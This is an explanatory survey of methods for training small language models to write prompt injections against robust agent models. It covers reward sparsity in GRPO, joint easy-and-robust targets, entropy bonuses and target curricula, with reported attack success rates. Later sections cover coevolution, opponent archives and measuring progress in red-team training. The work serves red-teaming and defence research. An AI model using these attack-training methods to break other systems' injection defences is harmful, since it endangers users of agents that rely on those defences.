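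Counting Ones probably exaggerates how completely a strong target defeats a weak attacker. A string with more ones always beats a string with fewer. But language models have many separate weaknesses, and a weak attacker may happen to find one that a much more capable target still has. This fits the gradual decline in success across the 600 pairs of attackers and targets.

The analogy is weakest when the target is frozen, meaning that nothing in the process changes it. Only the attacker is then learning, and it has no signal to learn from, so there is no coevolution. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* describes how coevolution can deteriorate into this condition, which it calls detachment, when one side becomes an almost fixed objective and the algorithm in effect optimises a single population. An attacker that trains against a frozen model is in this condition from the start.

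A frozen target also removes one way the bit strings recovered. Parasites with more than 75 ones lost some of those ones during disengagement, which brought the parasites back within reach of the hosts. A frozen model doesn't weaken while the attacker is failing, so the attacker has to close the whole gap.

However, a language-model attacker that never succeeds won't necessarily lose its skills. An evolutionary algorithm keeps copying and mutating strings when all their scores are equal, but a training algorithm that compares attempts within a group makes no change based on equal scores, so the attacker may stay as it is. The exception is training that includes a penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used to keep their attacker close to the original language model. With no successes to offset it, that penalty could gradually undo what the attacker had learned, much as mutation did to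 the hosts.

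## Prompt-injection attackers that start with no successes

Researchers who train language models to write prompt injections often use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. In 2025 and 2026, they developed several ways to train attackers even when they rarely succeed. These methods weren't enough against the most robust targets, where a small attacker may not succeed even once. Researchers succeeded against those targets by first training the attacker on a series of easier ones.

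### Learning from differences within a group

For each task, the attacker writes a group of K attacks, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with positive advantages more likely and attacks with negative advantages less likely. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the success has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

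If each attack succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that a group is informative, with both a success and a failure, is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

Here (1 − s)^K is the chance that all K attacks fail, and s^K is the chance that they all succeed. For groups of 16, the formula gives:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that the group is informative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
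| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 |

An attacker that always succeeds needs a harder target, because it can learn as little from its current one as an attacker that always fails.

Larger groups of attacks can help when successes are rare, but not when the success rate is zero. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of about 700 attacks has an even chance of containing at least one success.

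*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every attempt in every group failed. The guide recommends starting with an easier task and checking before a run that rewards differ within some groups.

A faulty judge can hide the problem. If it wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, about 15 percent of groups of 16 will look informative even though no attack works, and the attacker may learn to fool the judge. Judge errors are less of a danger with prompt injection than with jailbreaks, because a program can often check whether the target carried out the injected action.

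### An easy target alongside a robust one

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an attacker with 8 billion parameters. It reached a success rate of about 60 percent against Llama 3.1 8B, an undefended model of the same size. Against commercial models and models with built-in defences, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training. Wen and colleagues blamed reward sparsity, meaning that successes were too rare to guide the attacker.

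Training on the easy model first did not solve this. The resulting attacker almost never succeeded against GPT-4o, and it still received almost no reward when training continued on GPT-4o. But partway through its training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally wrote attacks that also worked on a robust model. Training against only the easy model gave those attacks no extra reward, and further training made the attacker specialise in beating that model.

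Wen and colleagues therefore developed RL-Hammer, which tries every attack on an easy target and a robust target at the same time. The reward depends on which of them it beats:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Beats both targets | 1 |
| Beats only the robust target | α |
| Beats only the easy target | 1 − α |
| Beats neither | 0 |

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. Even if every attack fails on the robust target, some groups still contain rewards of both 0 and 1 − α, so the attacker can begin by learning to beat the easy target. When an attack happens to beat both targets, it gets a higher reward than attacks that beat only the easy one, so training favours it.

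Each attacker in these experiments wrote eight attacks per goal. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model never succeeded against GPT-4o. After joint training against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, it succeeded in 98 percent of tests.

Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the original language model, because even a weak penalty noticeably lowered the attacker's rewards. An attacker doesn't need to remain a good general-purpose model, so it loses little by drifting.

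An attacker trained jointly on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92 percent of tests against GPT-5-mini but none against GPT-5. With joint training on all three models, the success rate against GPT-5 rose to 72 percent.

Joint training works only if some attacks that succeed on the easy model also succeed on the robust one. Otherwise, the attacker only gets better at beating the easy model. Trying every attack on both models also doubles the number of queries.

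### Partial credit for failed attacks

A reward of 0 or 1 is the same for every failed attack, even if some came closer to working. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) had GPT-4o-mini estimate the probability that each new attack was better than the best one so far. They added this estimate to the reward, so two failed attacks could receive different rewards. The reward also depended on whether the attack worked and, in the main experiments, on whether the target still completed its user's task.

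The attacker had only 1.5 billion parameters and could make up to 260 attempts at each combination of user task and injected goal. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them in turn and tested the results on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against software agents:

| Version | Success against GPT-4.1-nano | Success against GPT-5-nano |
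|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No comparison of attacks | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Partial credit made little difference against GPT-4.1-nano, where the attacker already succeeded often. Against GPT-5-nano, it raised the success rate by almost 12 percentage points when the attacker was trained, but by only 2 points when the attacker's weights stayed fixed. Partial credit therefore helped mainly as a training signal.

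However, this signal is only a prediction, which GPT-4o-mini makes without seeing how the target responded to either attack. If the prediction is wrong for a particular target, the attacker may learn to write attacks that GPT-4o-mini rates highly but that still fail. The experiment also doesn't show that partial credit can help an attacker that has no successes, because the version without partial credit still succeeded against GPT-5-nano in a quarter of the tests.

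### Making the most of rare successes

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the 0-or-1 reward but changed how the attacker learns from it. They found that ordinary GRPO has two problems when successes are rare. The attacker copies the first few attacks that work and stops trying others, often before finding one that works widely. Failures also vastly outnumber successes, so the successes have too little influence on training.

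PISmith counters the loss of variety by giving the attacker a bonus for higher entropy. Entropy measures how widely the attacker spreads its probability over possible next words, so an attacker that always writes nearly the same thing has low entropy. The bonus is up to ten times stronger when few attacks succeed. It switches off above a set level of entropy because too much entropy could make the attacker's text incoherent.

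PISmith also multiplies the advantages of successful attacks by up to five when successes are rare. In a group of 16 attacks with one success, ordinary GRPO gives that success an advantage of 3.9, which balances the failures' combined −3.9. PISmith raises the success's advantage to about 17 and leaves the failures' advantages unchanged.

Yin, Geng and colleagues tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It trained on 100 examples from one dataset, and the researchers then tested it on 13 datasets. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

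| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The entropy bonus accounted for most of the improvement. Giving extra weight to successes helped little until the attacker tried enough different attacks to find some. The comparison with ordinary GRPO does not fully isolate these two changes, because PISmith also drops the penalty for drifting from the original model, which the ordinary version kept. RL-Hammer reached 48 percent in the same tests and used twice as many training queries.

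Training an attacker on too narrow a set of tasks can also keep its success rate low. On AgentDojo, a PISmith attacker trained on office tasks succeeded in 24 percent of single attempts against GPT-5-nano. Adding training tasks from a different benchmark raised the figure to 52 percent, with the same attacker model and target.

Another common way to improve GRPO is to discard groups with identical rewards and draw new ones. Yin, Geng and colleagues point out that this would discard almost every group when the target is very robust. They also write that red teams can't easily adjust the difficulty of the task, because it depends on the target. Three of them later helped develop a method that adjusts the difficulty by changing the target.

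### When no attack succeeds

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, distinguish sparse reward, where a few attacks succeed, from zero reward, where none do, which they call a cold start. They encountered a cold start with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a flagship model called Sol, a mid-range model called Terra and a fast, cheaper model called Luna.

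The attacker was again Qwen3-4B. When the researchers used PISmith to train it directly against Luna or Terra, it never succeeded in the final tests. It also never succeeded when they used RL-Hammer, with Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target.

PISmith's extra weight on successes can't help if there are none. The entropy bonus can still change what the attacker writes, but the reward doesn't show which changes are improvements. RL-Hammer's attacker did get some reward, but only for attacks that beat Llama 3.1 8B, and those attacks failed on the GPT-5.6 models.

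In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found the same barrier outside red teaming. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a network with ten branches of ten points each and asked it to find the path along the branch that led to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded, even after ordinary reinforcement learning.

They then tried three more elaborate methods. One rewarded the model for producing at least one correct answer in several tries, to encourage variety. The other two gave credit for individual steps. All three worked on a smaller network that the model could already solve about 20 percent of the time, but failed on the large one.

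The step-by-step rewards failed partly because they still depended on success. They measured whether a step made a correct final answer more likely, so if no continuation ever reached a correct answer, every step earned zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to judge the steps. These models could solve the large network 65 or 85 percent of the time, and at least half of their step scores were nonzero. The smaller model still didn't learn, and its answers often deteriorated into repeated characters.

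That result gives some reason to doubt that partial credit would overcome a cold start in red teaming. The analogy is loose, though, because Chen and colleagues' comparison model scores whole attacks and can distinguish between two failed attacks before any attack has succeeded.

The model did learn to solve the large networks, with the same training algorithm, when the training data also included easier networks with five branches of five points each. Adding networks with only two branches didn't help it solve the large ones, because it learned to check two branches and then answer. Networks with only two points per branch didn't help either, because the model learned to look up the answer directly.

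### Choosing the next target

Yin, Jin and colleagues applied the same idea to red teaming. They kept the tasks fixed and trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets, which they called a target curriculum. Like reduced virulence in the bit-string game, this means the losing side can sometimes win.

At every stage, the attacker must have a reasonable chance of producing informative groups against its next target. Instead of estimating this chance directly, the researchers use a simpler test:

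1. Stop training the attacker and try it on the final target, using the training tasks.
2. If any attack succeeds, train on the final target and finish.
3. Otherwise, try the attacker on the other available targets and choose the most robust one that it sometimes beats.
4. Train on that target, then return to step 1.
5. If the attacker can't beat any of the targets, report failure.

The test takes much less compute than a full round of training that turns out not to work. However, the procedure doesn't rule out targets that the attacker has already trained on. An attacker that has learned to beat one target but none of the harder ones could keep returning to that target, and the procedure would never report failure. A developer would need to limit the number of repeats.

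The required success rate is also very low. One success in thousands of attempts would pass the test, but a rate that low might provide too few informative groups to train on.

### The missing middle step

The researchers trained the attacker on software-development tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases. They then tested it on the whole benchmark, which also covers shopping and everyday tasks. The table gives success rates for single attempts (ASR@1) and for ten attempts at each case (ASR@10):

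| Training | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only, with PISmith | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Luna together, with RL-Hammer | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only, with PISmith | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Terra together, with RL-Hammer | Terra | 0% | 0% |
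| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of first target mattered a great deal. Both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano gave the attacker enough successes to learn from, but only GPT-5-nano prepared it for Luna. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini, the easier target, had learned a kind of attack that more robust models reject. The two-branch networks had also learned a habit from an easier task that didn't carry over.

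The attacker also had to train on Luna before it could learn to attack Terra. Before the final stage, the researchers tested two attackers on Terra, giving each one ten attempts at each of the 180 training cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The one also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts and at least once in 6.1 percent of the cases.

Those percentages amount to about 34 successes across 11 cases, or roughly three in ten attempts per case on average. At that rate, almost every group of 15 attacks on one of these cases would be informative. The 11 cases were enough to start training, even though the attacker initially learned nothing from the other 169.

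Zero successes in 1,800 attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average success rate was below about one in 600, so success may still have been possible. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra ended with a success rate of 1.2 percent on the same training tasks, so it may have had a few successes during training. If so, they came too rarely or too late to raise its success rate much further.

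The three-stage attacker also had more total training than the two-stage one. This could explain part of its advantage, but probably not most of it, because only the three-stage attacker had any successes to build on when the Terra stage began.

The headline figure of 45 percent includes the cases used for training. On the everyday and shopping tasks, which it hadn't trained on, the attacker broke about 39 percent of cases within ten attempts. So it hadn't just memorised solutions to the training tasks, though it did better on the kind of task it had trained on.

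### Transfer to models outside the curriculum

If the attacker had only learned peculiarities of Terra, its attacks should have failed on other companies' models. Yin, Jin and colleagues tested it on six models that it had never trained on:

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
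| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before any training, the same 4-billion-parameter model had no successes against five of these targets and succeeded in only 0.2 percent of cases against Muse-Spark-1.2. The SecOPD result is notable because its developers designed it to resist attackers that adapt to a defence.

Transfer was weaker when both the model and the type of task were new. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker broke 80 percent of the software-development cases it had trained on, 47 percent of everyday cases and 15 percent of shopping cases. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, it broke 29.9 percent of cases against Terra. The rate ranged from 17.7 percent on office tasks to 91.4 percent on tasks in the messaging service Slack.

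A partly successful attacker is also a good starting point for more training. A further stage of training on Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the attacker's ASR@10 against that model from 35.5 to 82.3 percent. It also raised ASR@10 against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3 from 22.0 to 73.9 percent, although the attacker had not trained on that version and Meta had reported that it resisted prompt injection better. A developer who keeps a trained attacker may therefore not need a new curriculum for every release.

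The researchers couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the series. When they tested the Terra attacker on it, ASR@10 was 7.3 percent overall and 16.7 percent on the software-development tasks. The attacker that entered the Terra stage started at only 6.1 percent on those same tasks. Sol therefore meets the criterion for a further stage, but how much the attacker would improve is unknown.

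### When no intermediate target exists

A curriculum needs target models with a suitable range of difficulty. If the attacker beats every easy target but never the next hardest one, the developer has to find or create a model of intermediate difficulty.

*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) creates intermediate targets by training the final target on harmful material, producing three versions with safety behaviour weakened by different amounts. The attacker then trains against them in order, from the weakest to the strongest. Only someone who can retrain the target can use this method, such as its developer or anyone working with a model whose weights are public.

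The extra training may also give the weakened versions flaws that the original lacks. An attacker could then learn to exploit those flaws, just as the GPT-4o-mini attacker learned something that didn't help against Luna. Testing the attacker on the original model between stages would reveal this early.

Giving Terra less time to think would barely help a developer who wants to make it easier to attack. The curriculum-trained attacker's ASR@10 was 48.4 percent at low reasoning effort, 45.0 percent at medium and 43.6 percent at high.

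Another option is to use all the available targets at once. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed networks of every difficulty, the model learned to solve the hardest ones, and the researchers didn't have to work out in advance which easier networks would help. Wen and colleagues' success against GPT-5 with three joint targets also suggests that this approach can work. It requires more queries, and the attacker must still learn something from at least one target that helps it against the next.

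The attacker could also begin by imitating successful attacks from people or other models, then train with reinforcement learning. Prakash and Buvanesh mention this approach but deliberately exclude it from their experiments. A red team can use it only if someone has already broken the target or a similar one.

If none of these options is available, the search ends without a trained attacker, but that doesn't mean the target is secure. Training a small attacker directly against Terra also produced a success rate of zero, but the same attacker later broke 45 percent of the cases.

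### Benchmark scores and the route to a target

The curriculum changes how well a capability gap can predict an attacker's success. Learning to write prompt injections shouldn't teach a model much physics or law, so the attacker's score on an exam such as MMLU-Pro probably changed little. If so, the gap between its score and Terra's stayed about the same while its ASR@10 rose from 0 to 45 percent. The curve fitted to the 600 pairs can't show a rise in success when the gap stays the same.

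The gap may still help predict whether an untrained attacker will have any successes to learn from. Once training begins, the attacker's current success rate against the next target is more informative, and a red team can measure it directly.

General ability is also a poor guide to which targets belong in the curriculum. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both small, inexpensive models, but training on one produced almost no progress, while training on the other made successful attacks on Luna possible. The result depended on whether the attacks that worked on the easier model had something in common with those that worked on the harder one.

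The attacker's own ability still matters. Even after the full curriculum, the attacker did much worse against Terra than against Luna. Yin, Geng and colleagues expect larger attackers to find more varied attacks with the same amount of training. Researchers could test this by training attackers of several sizes on the same curriculum and checking whether the larger ones can skip the middle step.

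## Number games, cycling and archives of past opponents

The targets in the curriculum experiments never changed, so an attacker that succeeded more often had become better at breaking them. A rising success rate is harder to interpret when the defender is learning too. The attacker may have improved, or the defender may have forgotten how to stop an old attack while learning to stop a new one.

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) designed three games to study this problem. Each player is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. As in Counting Ones, researchers can see from the numbers whether the players are really improving.

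### Three number games

In the simplest game, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 players compete against each other. According to Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, both populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents per generation. When each player met only one, the populations periodically disengaged and lost their gradient, the differences in score that selection acts on. A single contest can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, so even a modest lead for one side gives most players in a population the same score.

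In the second game, each player has ten numbers, and the player with the higher number in the position where they differ most wins. A player with a 5 in every position, totaling 50, loses to a player with one 9 and nine 2s, totaling 27, because they differ by 4 in the position with the 9 and by only 3 everywhere else.

Populations playing this game specialised in a few positions at a time, and no good all-round player evolved. Researchers call this focusing, or overspecialisation. A number that decides no contests has no effect on a player's score, so mutations can lower it without penalty. A defender could similarly become very good at stopping the attacks it meets most often while losing resistance to the rest.

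The third game reverses the rule, so the position where the players differ least decides the contest. Two numbers per player are enough to create a loop:

| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Number that counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | second | (1,6) |
| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | second | (4,5) |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | first | (2,4) |

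A population can go from (2,4) to (4,5), then to (1,6) and back to (2,4), beating its previous self at every step. If the aim is to raise both numbers, (4,5) is the best of the three, with a total of 9, yet it loses to (1,6), which has a total of 7.

With ten numbers per player, this rule could even push the players' true quality down. Noble rules out random drift as the cause, so selection was favouring worse players. The players improved only relative to the opponents they happened to face.

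Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, distinguishes subjective fitness, which is a score against particular opponents, from objective fitness, which measures general quality. An attack success rate against the current defender is a measure of subjective fitness. In Richter's example, one player in a five-player tournament wins all four of its games, but the results don't show whether that player is good or the other four are poor.

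### Loops that do not stop progress

A loop in the rules doesn't have to trap the search. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analyse the third game using an algorithm that makes a small random change to a player with two numbers and keeps the new version if it beats the old one.

The new version wins only if it is higher on the number that changed least. Every change the algorithm keeps therefore raises that number, while the other is as likely to fall as to rise. Each number is sometimes the one that changes least, so over many steps both go up. Funes and Pujals prove that the numbers rise at a constant average speed if they have no upper limit.

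In other games too, the search moves in the average direction of the winning changes. If those changes cancel out exactly, the search wanders at random, and requiring each new player to beat the last N players doesn't help, although such perfectly balanced games should be very rare. Funes and Pujals also describe a deceptive game in which the search moves steadily towards players that lose to their own ancestors.

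The proof for the third game covers a single line of players with two numbers each, so it doesn't contradict the decline in populations whose players have ten numbers each. Whether a loop does any harm depends on both the game and the algorithm.

Bucci and Pollack showed that number games can represent a large class of coevolution problems. They then tested an algorithm designed to remedy both focusing and intransitivity, and found that focusing in a game without loops could cause more trouble than intransitivity. A red team that looks only for cycling could miss focusing, which may be the more serious problem.

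The two problems can also occur together. When the biggest difference between the players' corresponding numbers decides the contest, loops are impossible with two numbers per player but possible with three. For example, (3,1,0) beats (0,3,2), which beats (2,0,4), which beats (3,1,0). Loops may therefore have contributed to the specialisation in the ten-number game.

*Application of Fitness Sharing to Focusing on Coevolutionary Algorithms*, by Sato and Arita, proposes countering overspecialisation by making players that behave alike share credit. That may not be enough to produce all-round players, since sharing credit in Cartlidge and Bullock's matching game produced two groups of specialists instead.

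### Testing every generation against every other

Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past opponents, and global progress means doing better against all possible opponents. An attacker's success rate during training measures only local progress.

Cliff and Miller introduced a test for historical progress in 1995. The researcher saves the best player from each generation on both sides. After the run, every saved player meets the saved opponents from its own generation and all earlier ones, and the researcher tabulates the results. Nolfi and Floreano later added opponents from future generations, so every generation of one side meets every generation of the other.

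The following invented example shows the results for an attacker from generation 6 in two different runs:

| Defender's generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in a run with steady gains | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | loses |
| Attacker in a run that cycles | wins | loses | wins | loses | wins | loses |

Both attackers beat the previous defender and lose to the current one, so recent results don't distinguish the two runs. Tests against older defenders show that the attacker in the cycling run can no longer beat generations 2 and 4. In a full table, steady gains appear as a smooth change from losses to wins, regular cycling as diagonal bands, and disengagement as a large block of identical results.

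Real tables are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, examined 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and the other ten had an irregular, tartan-like pattern of lines and rectangles. None had the regular bands that cycling should produce.

Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this interpretation by evolving players of rock-paper-scissors, a game in which cycling is easy to produce. With a simple encoding of the players' strategies, the populations completed a full cycle about every 40 generations, and the bands appeared. But irregular cycling and random drift both produced a tartan pattern. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend also looking at what the players do, such as how often each population plays rock. For a red team, this would mean reading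 the attacks and checking whether old kinds return.

Saving only the best player of each generation can also hide problems. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, point out that which player is saved depends on how the researcher defines "best", and that one successful player reveals little about the rest of the population. They instead average the results of all players on one side against all players on the other.

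For 500 generations with 25 players on each side, the full method takes 156 million contests, compared with 275,000 for the simple one. Saving only every tenth generation reduces the full method's total to about 1.6 million. Another option is to keep a sliding window of recent generations, but a window shorter than the cycle could miss the return of an old strategy.

Developers can run the same kind of test on saved versions of language models. Testing 20 attackers against 20 defenders, with 500 attacks for each pair, would take 200,000 attempts. Even if the resulting table shows steady gains, it covers only opponents from one training run. To estimate global progress, researchers also need opponents that trained separately.

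### The hall of fame

If the test shows forgetting, the obvious remedy is an opponent archive. Rosin and Belew proposed one called the hall of fame in 1997. For attackers and defenders, it works as follows:

1. At the end of each generation, add a copy of the best attacker to one archive and a copy of the best defender to another.
2. Draw a random sample of past defenders, with every generation equally likely.
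3. Test the new attackers against that sample and select those with the best average scores.
4. Select new defenders in the same way, using past attackers.

Suppose a population in the third number game has moved from (4,5) to (1,6), and both are in the archive. The old player (2,4) beats (1,6) but loses to (4,5), so it wins only half its contests. A player such as (5,7) beats both, so selection now favours real improvement over a return to (2,4).

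The sample gradually fills with old opponents. After 1,000 generations, a random sample of ten past champions has only about a one in ten chance of including any from the last ten generations. Miconi and Channon call this ossification, because more and more of the selection pressure becomes fixed. They cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots evolved with a hall of fame made more historical progress, meaning they were better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings they made less global progress, losing more often than they won against robots evolved without a hall of fame.

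Keeping only the most recent champions avoids some of this, but these champions tend to resemble one another when evolution slows. Miconi and Channon's own algorithm has no separate archive. It pits randomly chosen players against one another and removes a player after N defeats, so strong older players stay in the population as long as they can compete.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* describes a compromise that combines each player's score against one long-standing opponent, called a marker, with its average score against a sample of current opponents. The algorithm replaces the marker only occasionally.

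In rock-paper-scissors, players that evolved with a marker came very close to the ideal of playing each move equally often. Their divergence from it was 0.0005, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.088 for the same evolutionary algorithm without a marker. In a version with 1,000 moves, the divergence was 0.0108 with the marker and 0.0114 without it, so the marker made little difference.

### Keeping opponents that separate candidates

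An average score doesn't show which opponents a player can beat, so Pareto archives keep the results against each opponent separate. One attacker dominates another if it does at least as well against every archived defender and better against at least one. The algorithm keeps the attackers that no other attacker dominates.

In the earlier example, attacker A beats defenders X and Z, B beats Y and Z, and C beats only Z. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so the algorithm keeps A and B. It also has to keep X and Y, because without X, B would appear to dominate A, and without Y, A would appear to dominate B. The algorithm can delete Z because all three attackers beat it.

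A defender therefore stays in the archive if it distinguishes between two attackers, even if it is neither strong nor recent. De Jong developed algorithms of this kind in 2004 and 2005. One of them, MaxSolve, limits the archive to a fixed size and removes dominated and redundant opponents to make room.

Noble reports that a Pareto method outperformed ordinary coevolution at evolving strategies for Texas hold'em poker. Poker is a good test because a strategy's success depends heavily on who else is playing. A player who bluffs constantly may do well against cautious opponents and badly against others, and an average score would hide the difference.

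The rule may become less selective as the archive grows. With hundreds of defenders, most attackers are likely to beat at least one defender that another attacker can't, so few attackers dominate any others. Testing every attacker against every defender also soon takes too much computation, so the algorithm has to work with a sample.

### Robots that chase and escape

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four ways of choosing opponents. It simulated small round robots, with predators chasing prey around a square arena three metres wide. A predator scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for touching the prey sooner, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

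The first method was an ordinary hall of fame. The second, MaxSolve*, was a variant of de Jong's algorithm with room for 25,000 opponents. It kept robots that had done well against opponents from some periods of the run, so it is only an indirect test of keeping opponents that separate candidates. The third, Archive*, evolved ten populations on each side and put their champions into a shared hall of fame.

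The fourth method, Generalist, came from earlier work by Simione and Nolfi and used no archive. It kept 80 predators and 80 prey and trained the predators as follows, with the same procedure for the prey:

1. Play every predator against every prey.
2. Choose ten predators at random, then choose the ten prey that do best against them.
3. Copy those predators and train the copies against the ten prey for 20 generations.
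4. Test the trained copies against all 80 prey, including the 70 they didn't meet in training.
5. Replace the worst predators with any copies that do better, then start again.

The fourth step catches predators that have improved against their training opponents but become worse against others.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times and gave every run the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. They then took the best predator and the best prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Most of these opponents came from other runs, so the results are a reasonable measure of global progress:

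| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, so none got stuck in an endless cycle. Generalist was significantly better than the other three on both sides, and it was the only method whose robots improved in every phase of the run. With the other methods, the robots sometimes got worse for a while before improving again.

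Archive* was significantly better than the ordinary hall of fame. Its ten populations split the same budget, so the greater variety of opponents more than made up for each population receiving less training. Nolfi and Pagliuca also conclude that Archive* outperformed MaxSolve*, but the difference in the direct comparisons did not meet their own threshold for statistical significance.

Even the best method left weaknesses. One Generalist predator was usually effective, but when a particular prey moved back and forth, the predator spun on the spot. It had met few or no opponents in training that exposed this problem, so selection had not removed it.

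The experiment is less informative about an attacker that never wins. The researchers made the predators slower than the prey so that neither side would reach the highest or lowest possible score. The scores were also graded, so a predator that caught its prey in 60 seconds scored higher than one that took 80. A failed prompt injection usually scores zero, however close it came to working.

### What an archive costs

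An archive of small robots needs little storage. By a rough calculation, the hall of fame in the predator-prey experiment ended with at least 90,000 champions on each side, but each was a neural network with 25 internal units. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand complete copies would need 16 terabytes. A red team would probably save a copy only after a substantial change to the model.

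Evaluation is likely to be the larger expense. Testing each attack on ten defenders instead of one requires ten times as many responses, and an attack on a software agent may take many steps. Sampling fewer defenders saves money but makes the scores noisier. Nolfi and Pagliuca's archive methods reduced this noise by testing all 40 candidates in a generation against the same ten opponents.

Old opponents also go out of date, so an attacker may spend much of its training learning to exploit weaknesses that the developer fixed long ago. Random new opponents avoid this problem, but they never become stronger. Nolfi and Pagliuca cite earlier experiments in which training against random opponents gave considerably worse results than a version of MaxSolve.

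A defender has more reason than an attacker to train against past opponents, because real attackers can still use old attacks. An attacker gains nothing directly from beating a defender that nobody uses any more, so practice against old defenders is worthwhile only if it helps against the current one or if an old weakness might return.

### When every archived defender wins

An archive of past opponents prevents forgetting by continuing to test players on skills they once had. It can't help an attacker that has never succeeded if every defender in the archive is also too strong. A Pareto comparison doesn't help either, because attackers that lose to every defender all get the same results.

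A hall of fame built around a frozen target would contain only copies of the same model. One built during coevolution may include weaker defenders from early in the run, but only if the defender started out weak. Developers usually begin with a model that has already had safety training, so they may have to add easier defenders themselves.

Suppose an archive contains 100 defenders. The attacker has no chance against 90 of them and succeeds 20 percent of the time against the other ten. If it trains with groups of 16 attacks, and each group targets one randomly chosen defender, about one group in ten will be informative, compared with none if the archive held only the 90 harder defenders.

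Sending each attack in a group to a different random defender would produce successes in about 28 percent of groups. But an attack might then succeed only because its defender was easier, and training would reinforce it even if it was no better than the rest. It is safer to test all the attacks in a group on the same defenders and to choose easier defenders more often while the attacker is weak.

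Pareto archives have a related problem. A defender that stops every current attack gives all the attackers the same result, so an algorithm may delete it as uninformative. That defender could be the model the red team wants to test. Miconi and Channon mention Bongard's method of saving tests that are currently too difficult and reusing them later. A red team could likewise keep its final target outside the archive and periodically try the attacker on it, as the curriculum experiments did before each new stage.

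The easier defenders must also teach something that works on harder ones, as GPT-5-nano did in those experiments and GPT-4o-mini did not.

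## Weak Go programs that beat a superhuman one

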